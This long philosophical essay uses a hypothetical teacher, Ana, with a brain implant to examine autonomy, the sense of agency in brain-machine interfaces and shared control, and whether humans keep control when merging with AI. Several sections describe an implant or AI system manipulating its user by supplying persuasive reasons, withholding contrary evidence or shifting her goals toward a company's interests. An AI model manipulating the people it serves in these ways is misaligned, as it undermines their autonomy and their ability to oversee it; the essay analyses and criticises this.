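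The people who check a child's education, however, have already been through the process and can recognise when it is going wrong. If Ana is among the first to be augmented, everyone who checks her progress will be less augmented than she is and will lack that experience.

Slow change would still give those people time to object. Spread over ten years, 100 steps would come about five weeks apart, long enough for Ana's sister to notice that Ana has stopped talking about her pupils. If a harmful effect took a year to show, her doctors would discover it about ten steps late. If she took all 100 steps in a single month, they would discover it only after the last one. But waiting puts people at a disadvantage when others don't wait. Shulman warns that intense competition could force emulations to adopt changes that made them more productive, even at a higher risk of insanity or altered values.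 Similarly, a school that wanted augmented teachers by September might press Ana to skip the pauses between her updates.

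## Autonomy when part of the deciding is artificial

Ana could pass every check on her values and still resign from her school because of a wish that began in her implant. Suppose she has taught for twenty years when the implant starts to bring up a career designing online courses. Over several months she comes to want it. When she asks herself why, the implant supplies reasons. The work pays better, she could do it sitting down as her disease advances, and a good course might reach more children than she will ever teach. All of this is true. Ana thinks it over, agrees and resigns.

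Whether she resigned autonomously depends on what autonomy requires. Roughly, it means governing one's life by motives that are one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), theories usually include conditions of competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and conditions of authenticity, which concern whether the motives are really the person's own. Ana is competent, so the dispute is about authenticity. A person can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs the rest of her life well. So even if Ana's resignation wasn't autonomous, that wouldn't mean she had stopped governing the rest of her life.

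### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains his examples of three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to get it back if it faded. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers turned his idea into the hierarchical view of autonomy, which holds that a desire is a person's own if they endorse it through these higher-level desires.

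Ana endorses her desire. Frankfurt later added that the person must be wholehearted about the desire and that it must fit with the rest of their psychology. Ana meets these conditions too, since she has always cared about how children learn. On this view her resignation is autonomous, though it wouldn't be if she had been dismayed to find herself filling in application forms.

Gerald Dworkin held a similar view but revised it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain. He stopped requiring people to identify with their desires. Instead, he required, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they do. Ana can ask this. On his revised view, an implant that distracted her whenever she began to doubt her new plan would count against her autonomy.

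A passage in Frankfurt's 1971 article is less favourable to Ana. He wrote that people exercise freedom of the will in *securing* a match between the desires they act on and the desires they want to act on. People without this freedom may feel its absence when they realise that the match is "only a happy chance". Ana's desires match, but the implant, rather than Ana, may have made them match.

Her approval of the wish could also have come from the implant. If she must approve of that approval for it to be hers, she must also approve of the second approval, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses to this regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman rely on the structure of a person's attitudes, while Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele rely on how the person came to have them.

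### Ann and Beth

Mele's story of Ann and Beth, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is a problem for anyone who judges autonomy only by the structure of a person's mind. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because philosophy matters more to her than almost anything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work, examines her new priorities and approves of them wholeheartedly.

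1. Beth's desires, and her attitudes towards them, now have the same structure as Ann's.
2. On the hierarchical view, this structure determines whether a person is autonomous.
3. So if Ann is autonomous when she works all day, Beth is too.
4. But Beth isn't.
5. So the hierarchical view is false.

Frankfurt would reject the fourth step. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a well-integrated desire, how they came to have it "makes no difference" to their responsibility. A hierarchical theorist can add that nobody chose their starting values. Ann's ambition grew out of a childhood she didn't choose, so if an unchosen origin disqualifies Beth, it may disqualify Ann too. Michael McKenna similarly thinks that, for small children, it is "just dumb luck what values they start with".

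Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a kind boy who is only just becoming responsible for what he does. Manipulators give him a rascal's values while he sleeps, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him, though he wasn't responsible for his earlier kindness either. Mele points out that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and changed how he acted, and that he would probably have done nothing nasty if the manipulators had left him alone. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to Beth, who had much longer to shape her values. The reply about luck shows that autonomy can't require people to create themselves from nothing, but replacing an adult's values is still different from bringing up a child.

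It is less clear why manipulated people seem unfree. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts philosophers who attribute this to a lack of ultimate control over one's actions with those who attribute it to damaged psychological capacities. Readers may also be reacting to how badly the dean treated Beth. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) notes that manipulating someone seems either to undermine her autonomy or to use her as a mere means. One could separate the two by imagining that lightning rearranged Beth's values. Nobody would have used her, but her sudden devotion to work would still seem less her own than Ann's.

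The hierarchical view becomes more plausible as time passes. If Beth spends the next twenty years writing philosophy, arguing about it and sometimes wondering whether to stop, it would be odd to say that none of her work was hers. Those who agree with Mele then have to explain when the values became her own.

### How the wish arose

On Christman's historical view, whether a desire is autonomous depends on what the person would think of the process that produced it. If Ana would have resisted that process had she paid attention to it, the desire isn't autonomous. Her judgement of the process must also be free of distortion.

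Suppose she reads in the implant's log that it raised the idea of course design on eleven Sunday evenings, when she was tired and dreading the week, and never after a good lesson. She might accept this and say that those evenings had taught her something. If she is furious, her decision to resign fails Christman's test, however happy she was with it before she read the log. If she accepts it only because the implant calms her down whenever she reads about it, her acceptance doesn't count towards passing the test.

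Mele proposes a narrower condition, which concerns free action and moral responsibility. On his account, a person doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. They were responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, which they didn't consent to and weren't responsible for, suddenly and radically changed their values and made the action attractive.
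4. The new values either leave them unable to do otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could not, or are the only values that enable them to do otherwise.

An exceptionally kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values could meet all four. Ana doesn't, because her values never ruled out leaving teaching and the change took months. She also agreed to have the implant, though perhaps not to this use of it. That doesn't show she is responsible, because Mele's condition identifies only some of the people who aren't. For example, he doubts that a badly behaved boy with newly implanted kind values is responsible for his first good deed, though the condition doesn't cover him.

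Mele also doesn't think that values need a long history. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she might hold her values autonomously from the start. Ana's wish therefore isn't suspect just because it is new.

### Reasons that reach her and reasons that don't

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of moral responsibility that philosophers also apply to autonomy. In their theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the mechanism, or process, that actually produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

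Fischer and Ravizza don't require much responsiveness to reasons. In *Replies* (2000), they discuss Mele's example of Fred, whose fear of going out has kept him at home for ten years. He misses his daughter's wedding, though he would have run out if the house had been on fire. They consider him responsible for staying in, because the mechanism behind his behavior could respond to some reason to leave, but they aren't inclined to blame him. Ana passes this test easily if a pay cut or a letter from a pupil could have changed her mind.

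The boundary of Ana's mechanism is harder to identify. Suppose the implant passes on every reason for leaving but withholds evidence that most children never finish online courses. Ana responds sensibly to everything that reaches her, but the larger process that includes the implant doesn't respond to that evidence. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) defines rhetoric as the art of changing people's views for practical ends, whether or not this helps them find the truth, and argues that digital rhetoric undermines people's ownership of their views. An implant that would have argued equally well for teaching if its settings had favoured it is using rhetoric in this sense, even if all its claims are true.

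In *The Ethics of Thinking with Machines*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) raise the more troubling possibility that an AI system could learn how someone makes and justifies decisions, then supply justifications they will accept. The person might never be able to tell whether they would have chosen differently without it. Lyreskog and colleagues ask whether people risk being "gaslighted" by their own implants. They also cite evidence that people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. Ana's ability to explain her resignation would therefore be weak evidence of autonomy even without an implant. A better test would be to give the implant good evidence for staying and see whether any of it reached her.

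### Two implants with the same suggestions

Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, people must see themselves as agents whose choices have effects, and as fair targets for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment when they act from that mechanism. They must base both beliefs on the evidence they have. Ana can hardly take responsibility for the implant's part in her decisions while she doesn't know that it gives her new wishes. Once she knows, she might come to treat it as something she has to answer for, much as people do with their own quick temper.

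Bratman doubts that secret interference always prevents responsibility. He imagines a neurosurgeon who operates on him without his knowledge and leaves him with a coherent set of desires that responds strongly to reasons. She has wronged him, but he thinks it doesn't follow that the resulting person isn't a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza compare people under significant direct manipulation to marionettes. That comparison suits a surgeon who keeps controlling the person better than one who operates once and leaves, because a marionette moves only while someone controls it.

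Two implants that behave identically can differ in who controls them. Engineers trained Ana's private implant on her diaries, lesson plans and past decisions. She can read and correct what it has inferred about her, and nobody else can alter it. A company trained the leased implant on data from millions of customers and can replace its software overnight, while Ana can only change how often it makes suggestions. By coincidence, both would have given her the same suggestions on the same days, including the one about online courses.

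On the hierarchical view, Ana is equally autonomous with either implant, as long as her attitudes are the same. But the implants' suggestions depend on different things. The private implant would have dropped the subject of careers if Ana had told it to, whereas the leased one would have changed its suggestions if the company had wanted her to become an estate agent.

Whether the implant was trained on Ana's data matters least. Such training can make the implant resemble her without giving her control over it. A company could study her diaries to find out which arguments work on her. Her conscience, meanwhile, is her own even though other people did much of its training.

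Ana's power to change the implant matters more, though it doesn't have to be complete. Nobody can switch off their shyness, but people do change their thinking through practice and criticism. If the implant's ways of reasoning changed about as readily as Ana's own habits when she objected to them, that would be a good reason to call the implant's reasoning hers.

The company's access is the clearest difference between the two implants. Even if the company never uses it, Ana's wishes depend partly on people there deciding not to change them. Those people can also choose a change that suits the company, which makes their access different from the risk of a stroke. A stroke might change Ana's mind overnight too, but it has no purpose, and nobody concludes from that risk that her brain isn't hers. Lyreskog and colleagues warn that an implant could shift someone's moral judgements, political attitudes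 or shopping preferences towards outcomes that other people had programmed into it.

Ana could reasonably let the company make harmless updates without asking her first, such as fixing a fault that garbled her answers. But if an update changed the implant's goals, for example by making it favour careers with the company's business partners, she would need to be able to refuse the update and go on thinking as before. She may not have that option if the implant has replaced damaged tissue and old versions stop working.

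### Ana's position among other people

On relational views, autonomy depends partly on a person's relationships and social position. Supporters point to people who accept oppressive lives after careful reflection, and so meet tests of autonomy based only on how they decided. Philosophers such as Marina Oshana argue that these people still lack autonomy because others have too much power over them. On this view, if the company could withdraw part of Ana's memory when she ignored its advice, that power would count against her resignation being autonomous, even if she had gladly agreed to the arrangement.

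Paul Benson argues that autonomous people also need enough self-worth to trust their own ability to decide. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of human-computer interaction research, describes adolescents who used language models to write college application essays. The essays were less personally meaningful than ones students wrote alone, yet the students thought AI-generated essays were better and lost confidence in their own abilities. If the implant has been right so often that Ana treats all her doubts as mistakes, she may be doing little more than deferring to it when she agrees.

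Critics reply that such conditions build a political ideal into the definition of autonomy. A woman who freely and thoughtfully joins a strict religious order would lose her autonomy just because she promised to obey. A more modest relational view could require only that people be able to reconsider. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says that people need to be able to refuse or leave, to revise their aims, and to take part in governing the systems that structure their choices. It warns that an AI delegate could pursue a person's stated goal while making them less able to change it. Ana may not be able to give up her implant without losing part of her mind, whereas a nun can usually leave her convent with her mind intact.

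The theories can lead to different conclusions about Ana's autonomy because each uses a different test. If she would be furious to learn how her wish arose but never finds out, that counts against her autonomy on the historical view but not on the hierarchical view. If no evidence against the new job could change her mind, she fails the reasons-responsive test, even if she approves of the wish and its origin. If she passes all three tests but the company can punish her for disagreeing, that counts against her autonomy only on the relational view. Endorsement should probably count least in her case, because it is the easiest of these conditions for an implant to produce.

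### Autonomy in a human-AI hybrid

In their 2026 position paper, Gutoreva and colleagues argue that people and AI systems should regulate each other. The person would set goals and make value judgements, while the system found patterns and explored possibilities. They draw on a theory of "System 0", in which AI filters and frames people's options before conscious thought begins. The theory fits Ana's wish, which she already had when she began to deliberate. But it also means that the implant had started to set goals, which Gutoreva and colleagues would leave to the person. They see the danger in unstructured delegation, where people hand over judgement without settling what they will keep for themselves.

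They suggest that researchers could measure how closely a person and an AI system are coupled by how far the person's conclusions differ from the system's suggestions. This would be a poor measure of autonomy. A teenager who always does the opposite of what her parents advise is as much under their influence as one who always obeys. Ana might also agree with the implant nine times in ten because it is usually right.

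Gutoreva and colleagues developed their framework mainly with chatbots in mind and acknowledge that nobody has directly validated it. In *Cognitive Hybridization*, Tabatabaei and Khalili call the idea of agency shared between humans and machines "under-specified" and say that their own model is also untested. Neither paper replaces the older theories, because a theory is still needed to explain what makes the human partner's goals her own.

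Two other recent papers ask narrower questions that would help with Ana's case. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice doesn't by itself give people control over what an assistant does for them, and examines whether they can revise an earlier direction. Ana signed her own resignation letter, but it also matters whether she could have stopped the suggestions months earlier. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) asks whether a person had real alternatives, whether their reasons were their own and whether they could have disagreed. It goes too far in saying that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, since Ana's consent at least shows that she didn't resign against her will. But her consent tells us little about where her reasons came from.

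### Whether autonomy requires independence

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's life, with one's own motives, "without external control". If every outside influence counted as control, nobody would have been autonomous, because people think in languages that others created and have long used writing and calculating tools to do some of their thinking. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, says that autonomous people can also take on binding obligations and affirm their attachments to others. They can even conclude that some ties are inescapable because those ties make them who they are.

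This is a good reply to anyone who objects to the implant merely because it is artificial or because Ana depends on it. If her sister had suggested designing courses, nobody would say that Ana's career change wasn't her own. However, Ana knows when her sister is talking, can ask what her sister stands to gain, and can hang up. Her sister also can't rewrite the part of Ana that weighs the advice. Demanding a neutral implant wouldn't help, because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral. The implant's designers would still be responsible for how it shaped her preferences.

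Depending on a device can increase a person's autonomy. Lyreskog and colleagues quote an epilepsy patient whose implant predicted how likely a seizure was. The device felt alien at first but came to seem part of the patient, who could now bake and shower safely and felt "more capable of making good decisions". They also describe a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who was manic and reckless while a brain stimulator was on, and disabled and depressed while it was off. The epilepsy implant gave its user information to act on, whereas the stimulator changed the state of mind in which the Dutch patient made every decision. Ana's implant was like the epilepsy implant when it only answered her questions, but it has become more like the stimulator by giving her a new wish.

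## The feeling of acting under shared control

Ana can have good reasons of her own for an action and still feel that something else moved her hand. She can also feel that she moved it when a machine produced most of the movement. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action the sense of agency, and it can differ from actually causing the action. They have long studied it in ordinary movements, and more recently in people who use brain signals to control cursors, robotic hands and their own paralysed limbs.

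### Where the feeling comes from

The comparator model is one leading explanation of why people feel that they control their movements. In this model, when Ana reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to her muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what she will see and feel. If the prediction matches what happens, she feels that she moved her arm. If someone knocks her elbow, the prediction doesn't match, and she doesn't feel that she made that movement. On a rival account, the comparison comes later, when people notice what has happened and check whether it fits what they meant to do.

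If the feeling of acting depends on a copy of a motor command, an implant that acts for Ana might have trouble producing it. If the feeling depends on whether she got the result she wanted, any implant that reliably delivers that result could produce it.

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people whether they felt in control. Their answers may reflect what they believe about the device as well as what they felt, so researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A person presses a key, a tone sounds a fraction of a second later, and the person estimates the gap. People usually judge the gap to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move.

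A common criticism is that binding may reflect the knowledge that one event caused another rather than the feeling of having acted. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for this. Its 27 volunteers pressed a key with a finger, and later with a robotic hand that they controlled by imagining a movement while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. On average, they judged the gap between the key press and the tone to be equally long in both tasks. The researchers took this to mean that sensations from the muscles aren't crucial to the sense of agency. But across trials, the estimates also had no detectable relation to the extent to which people said the robotic hand had moved by their own will.

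The equal averages also hide two opposite differences. At the shortest delay, people estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. At the longest delay, they estimated 624 with their own hand and 541 with the robotic one. If using one's own hand simply strengthened a feeling that makes delays seem shorter, people should have given lower estimates with their own hand at both delays. Everyone also did the robotic task second, when they were more tired. Self-reports have their faults, but they at least involve asking people about the feeling directly.

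### Blending two signals

Shared control is an arrangement in which a person's signals and a machine's own estimate jointly determine an action. In its simplest form, the result is a weighted average:

output = (1 − a) × user signal + a × machine signal

The weight *a* runs from 0, where the machine contributes nothing, to 1, where the user's signal has no effect. Suppose Ana is steering a wheelchair through her implant, with a post ahead. She steers 30 degrees left, while the chair's software steers 10 degrees right. Counting left as positive, the chair turns 30 − 40*a* degrees. At *a* = 0.5, it turns 10 degrees left, less than she wanted. At *a* = 0.8, the software reverses her direction and the chair turns 2 degrees right. At *a* = 0.75, the chair goes straight into the post, which either her turn or the software's might have avoided.

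How much of this Ana would notice depends on both the weight and how far the software's estimate is from hers. If she steers 30 degrees left and the software steers 28 degrees left, a weight of 0.8 sends the chair 28.4 degrees left, and she would probably feel that she had steered it herself. The same software would seem to follow her steering all week and override her only when the two estimates differed widely. Real systems can be harder to analyse, because the machine's estimate may depend partly on the user's signals.

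### A cursor that ignored its users

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, studied the feeling of control separately from actual control. Fifteen healthy volunteers learned to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. On each attempt, an arrow showed them which way to move it. The experimenters sometimes delayed the cursor, reversed it, or made it move at random, and then asked the volunteers whether they had felt in control.

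| What moved the cursor | Attempts on which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| Brain activity, with no added delay | 84% |
| Brain activity, 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Brain activity, in reverse | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| A random path unrelated to brain activity | 39% |

In the first three rows, brain activity determined the cursor's path, so *a* was 0. In the last row, the cursor moved at random, so *a* was 1, yet people still felt in control on about two attempts in five on average. Some people hardly ever felt in control of the random cursor, while others often did.

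The best predictor of whether volunteers felt in control was how often the cursor moved in the direction of the arrow. They were as likely as not to feel in control when it did so roughly 62 to 68 percent of the time. Beyond this, how well the software read their brain activity explained almost nothing. When a volunteer's brain signals were sending the cursor the wrong way, reversing the signals sent it the right way, so the volunteer could feel in control because of the interference.

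These results favour the view that people judge their agency by the outcome, at least with an unfamiliar and unreliable device. Delays of less than a second did not affect the volunteers' sense of agency, although a delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken it in ordinary movements. Longer practice might make people more sensitive to interference.

Caspar and colleagues found that people with more accurately decoded brain signals felt more control over the robotic hand, even though nobody had told them how accurate the decoding was. This fits the cursor experiment. Nobody was interfering with the robotic hand, so more accurate decoding meant it moved more often when people wanted it to.

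A machine can also strengthen the feeling by correcting what people see. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, people in virtual reality traced a path with a hand they couldn't see, while a ball showed them where it was. The researchers drew the ball halfway between the hand's actual position and the correct one, which amounts to setting *a* to 0.5. People believed the ball matched their hand, and the correction increased their sense of agency.

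A machine can sometimes start a person's movement without weakening their sense of agency. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which electrical pulses to the muscles made people respond faster in a pushing task. When the researchers timed the pulses to suit each person, participants kept their sense of agency.

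### Feeling a paralysed hand move

Evans's volunteers could only watch a cursor, but some implants let people feel the movement too. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) tested a man with a spinal cord injury who had used his implant for two years. A grid of 96 electrodes in his motor cortex picked up which of four hand movements he was attempting, and electrical pulses to his forearm could make his muscles perform it. On half the trials, the system produced the opposite movement.

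When the man could only see a virtual hand, he felt in control on 93.8 percent of the trials with the right movement and 5.2 percent of those with the opposite one. When he could only feel his own hand moving, the figures were 97.5 and 8.8 percent. When the two senses conflicted, he felt in control on 68.9 percent of trials where the movement felt right but looked wrong, and on 52.2 percent where it looked right but felt wrong. His sense of control therefore depended somewhat more on feeling the movement than on seeing it.

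In recordings from his motor cortex, the activity before the hand moved reflected the movement he was attempting. After the pulses began, it came to resemble the movement the machine was producing, even when he had attempted the opposite. The man himself could still tell the difference, and he nearly always denied being in control when he could tell from both senses that the movement was wrong. But an implant that keeps reading Ana's intentions after it starts to act may partly be reading the effects of its own action.

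One exceptionally practised man can't represent everyone who might use such a device, and he may have learned to recognise how particular patterns of stimulation felt. A later study, *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed his data and added data from healthy volunteers. According to EPFL's *Pre-movement alpha oscillations in motor cortex shape sense of agency* (2025), rhythms in the motor cortex before a movement began affected the sense of agency. So the outcome strongly influences the feeling, but the state of the brain before the movement also affects it.

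### AI copilots

Newer systems use AI to infer what the user is trying to do and help them do it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test with four people, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down. A cap recorded their brain activity, which software translated into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. An AI system used a camera to follow these movements, infer the participant's goal and help them reach it. Participants had to hold the cursor on each of eight targets for half a second, and use the arm to move four blocks to set positions.

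All four participants were significantly faster with the AI system. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and couldn't complete the task without it. His cursor control was almost four times better with assistance, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Eduardo Fernández, a neural engineer who wasn't part of the team, says on the same page that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user".

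The published results cover speed and success, and there is no measure of the sense of agency in UCLA's account. The results also don't establish Fernández's claim, because the experimenters set the goals. If the software had ignored a participant and moved a block to its assigned place, that would have counted as a success. A better test would let people choose their own goals in secret, including unlikely ones, and sometimes change their minds halfway. Assistance that relies on what people usually do with a block or a cup will work best when they want the usual thing. If Ana wanted to put her cup on the floor for the cat, the same assistance might hinder her.

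Even so, the paralysed man could do more with the copilot than without it. Someone who can't move a block at all gains little from having sole control of the arm. He might reasonably accept a high value of *a*, especially if he could lower it or stop the arm whenever he wanted.

### Whose sentence it is

Speech implants combine a person's signals with a machine's estimate in a similar way. Software uses brain activity to work out which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model helps choose the most likely sentence. Suppose Ana has lost her speech and tries to say "I want no pills." Her brain signals fit "no" three times as well as "new", but the language model rates "I want new pills" as ten times more likely than "I want no pills". Together these give odds of 10 to 3 in favour of "new", so the screen shows a request for new pills.

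If the implant waits for Ana to confirm each sentence, she can reject this one. When she corrects "new" to "no", the sentence is plainly hers, since the machine has only helped to transcribe it. It is less clear whether a sentence is hers when the implant finishes it. Suppose she gets as far as "Tell my sister" and the implant adds "I'm sorry about Thursday." She may confirm this because it is close enough and her own version would take two minutes. The British adults who seldom edited AI-written versions of their opinions could have made changes much more easily than Ana can.

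In *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024) propose giving the machine even more of the work. The user supplies a high-level intention and an AI agent works out the details. Ana might choose to apologise and let the agent write the apology. The researchers want to help people with cognitive impairments, who often can't use ordinary brain interfaces. But some of the people who most need this help may also find it hardest to check whether the agent's words express what they meant.

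Ana can be committed to a sentence she didn't write. A president who reads out a speechwriter's promise has made that promise, and if Ana understands and confirms the apology, she has apologised. But her sister shouldn't infer much from its wording. If the agent adds that Ana has hardly slept since the quarrel, it may have invented that detail, and Ana may have let it through because the rest was right. If the implant speaks before she can reject the sentence, her listeners have heard only a guess about what she wanted to say. Showing her the words decoded from her brain beside the model's version would help her see what the model had changed.

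### Losing the device

Laboratory studies measure agency over a single movement or keypress. Gilbert and his colleagues, who had criticised exaggerated claims about personality change under brain stimulation, studied agency by interviewing a woman over six years. She was in the first human trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* reports that, with the implant, she felt more capable of acting and had a stronger sense of continuity as an agent. She came to experience the device as part of herself. After its removal, she reported lasting trauma and a break in that continuity.

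The implant only gave her warnings, so its weight in the steering formula would have been 0. A device can therefore change what someone feels able to do with her life without taking over any of her actions.

Gilbert and his colleagues suggest that removing the device may have infringed her rights by taking away capacities it had given her. One woman's testimony can't show how often this happens. It is also hard to separate the loss of part of herself from the return of unpredictable seizures, which would seriously harm even someone who saw the implant as a mere tool. But her account supports Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that interfering with a device can be as serious as interfering with its user. Before surgery, a trial's organisers could at least agree with participants on who will maintain a successful implant when the trial ends, and what will happen if nobody can.

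### Responsibility when feeling and control come apart

*Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency* notes that the law may not hold people responsible for actions over which they feel no agency. With brain-controlled devices, this feeling doesn't reliably show whether the person or the device caused an action. Evans's volunteers felt in control on 39 percent of attempts in which the cursor did not respond to their brain activity. They felt no control on 42 percent of attempts in which it followed their brain activity 3.75 seconds late. If Ana's wheelchair injured a colleague, she might sincerely blame herself for a turn the software had made, or deny one she had commanded a few seconds earlier.

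A log of Ana's signals, the machine's signals and the weight given to each would be better evidence. If it showed that she steered left and the software reversed her command, whoever chose the weights would be mainly to blame. If both signals were for safe turns but the chair hit the post because it averaged them, neither signal alone would explain the accident. The fault would lie in the decision to average them, since the designers could have made the chair stop or follow one of the two routes.

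Even a complete log wouldn't prove what Ana intended, because the "user signal" it records is a machine's interpretation of her brain activity. In Caspar's experiment, the robotic hand sometimes moved when nobody had imagined a movement. If a stray signal like this started the wheelchair, the log might show a command Ana never meant to give.

Her responsibility would also depend on what she knew and could have prevented. If she knew the chair sometimes reversed her near obstacles and still took it through a crowded corridor, she would share the blame, like a driver who knows the brakes are faulty. If she had no warning and no way to stop it, having felt in control wouldn't make her guilty. But that feeling could delay the discovery of a fault, because users who believe they made a movement themselves have no reason to report it. A manufacturer therefore can't take a lack of complaints as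 evidence that its software rarely overrides users.

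## Whether a person stays in control when most of the thinking is artificial

Ana's wheelchair makes one turn at a time, so a good log can record whether she or the software made each one. But by the last stage of her story, artificial parts do 95 percent of the processing and contribute to nearly everything she does. Some of the people building brain implants and AI systems expect that she would still help decide what happens. Critics expect that she would have no say, or doubt that she would still exist.

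### What advocates and critics expect

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario" in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". This argument doesn't settle who would make the team's decisions. Altman thought the merge had already begun, with phones that "control us and tell us what to do when".

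In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk suggests a more definite role for people, saying that a superintelligent AI might use them as a "source of will, or purpose". He thinks that slow speech and typing weaken the link between human will and AI, and that implants could raise people's output a thousandfold, perhaps a millionfold. He says the idea may help make AI safe, but doesn't claim that it certainly will. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly predicts that people will need to fuse with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world.

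Phoenix, who told his TED audience that they would all get chips in the end, put the choice more starkly. TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If we stay separate, AI is not a tool. It's a replacement". He compares the merger to the moment two billion years ago when two cells became one and made complex life possible, and the description of his talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, gives his advice as "eat the AI". Biologists think that one cell took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. Mitochondria have survived, but they lost most of their genes, many of which moved to the host's nucleus. The comparison therefore leaves open whether Ana, if she took Phoenix's advice, would resemble the host or the cell it took in.

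Schneider doubts whether Ana would survive her enhancements. If Ana didn't, she wouldn't be there to control anything. But Schneider doesn't argue in her Nautilus article that a person who did survive would lose control.

The philosopher Émile Torres predicts a loss of control. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) expects our species to end up "disempowered, sidelined, and ultimately expunged", and sees this beginning with students who leave their thinking to chatbots. When Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used AI to generate a whole assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence, since many of them could have had the same few classmates in mind. Torres also claims that Altman's best case ends with most people enslaved and eliminated, though Altman's post presents merging as a way to avoid such a conflict. Torres argues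 more convincingly that some people may not get to merge, and that those who do will depend on whoever owns the computers.

### A small part can steer a large one

The share of processing that is artificial can't settle this dispute. A car's engine does nearly all the work of moving it, but the driver determines where it goes. If Ana's remaining 5 percent sets the goals that the artificial parts pursue, she may control the whole system. Conversely, a tiny chip could control a woman whose brain was almost entirely intact if it determined which of her wishes she acted on.

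It is more useful to ask how the parts are related. For the human part to be in control, three things should be true:

1. The whole would act differently if the human part judged differently.
2. The human part understands enough to judge.
3. The human part can refuse.

If Ana's judgement makes no difference, she has no more control than a football fan shouting advice at a television. As with the wheelchair's software, she might not notice this until she disagreed with the system. She could test her control by sometimes insisting on the slower train and seeing which one she ended up on, but a system that followed her decisions about trains might not follow her decisions about her career.

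To be in control, a person has to understand a decision as well as influence it. A toddler who presses buttons in a lift affects where it goes but isn't in charge of the journey. Ana would be in much the same position if she could approve or reject the artificial part's financial plan but couldn't follow it.

She also needs to be able to turn down a single plan and keep the rest of her mind running. If she could reject a plan only by switching off the artificial parts, she would have to give up most of her ability to think just to avoid one bad holiday, so she would hardly ever refuse.

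### The cortex and the limbic system

Musk argues that a much cleverer artificial layer could still serve Ana. The limbic system is a group of structures deep in the brain involved in emotion and motivation, and the cortex is the outer layer that does much of the thinking and planning. Musk says the cortex is far smarter but works largely to keep the limbic system happy, for example by making elaborate plans to get sex or tasty food. He says phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. An AI layer could do the same, and in a benign future it might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy".

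He has used the comparison for years. In a 2018 remark collected on organism.earth, he said that people may believe their thinking part is in charge when it is mostly their limbic system. The comparison does support the idea that a simple system can direct a more intelligent one. But it gives little reason to expect an AI layer to behave like a cortex, because the cortex serves the limbic system for reasons that would not apply to an AI system.

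The two parts of the brain evolved together. An animal whose cortex ignored its hunger and fear would have left few descendants, so natural selection kept the cortex's plans roughly in line with the body's needs. Nothing similar has shaped Ana and her AI system. Companies keep the systems that sell, and a system can sell well without serving its user's deeper interests.

The cortex also depends on Ana's body, so if it fails to keep her fed, it dies with her. An AI system running in a data centre would go on working for other customers after she died. Engineers could train it to protect her, but they would have to get that training right.

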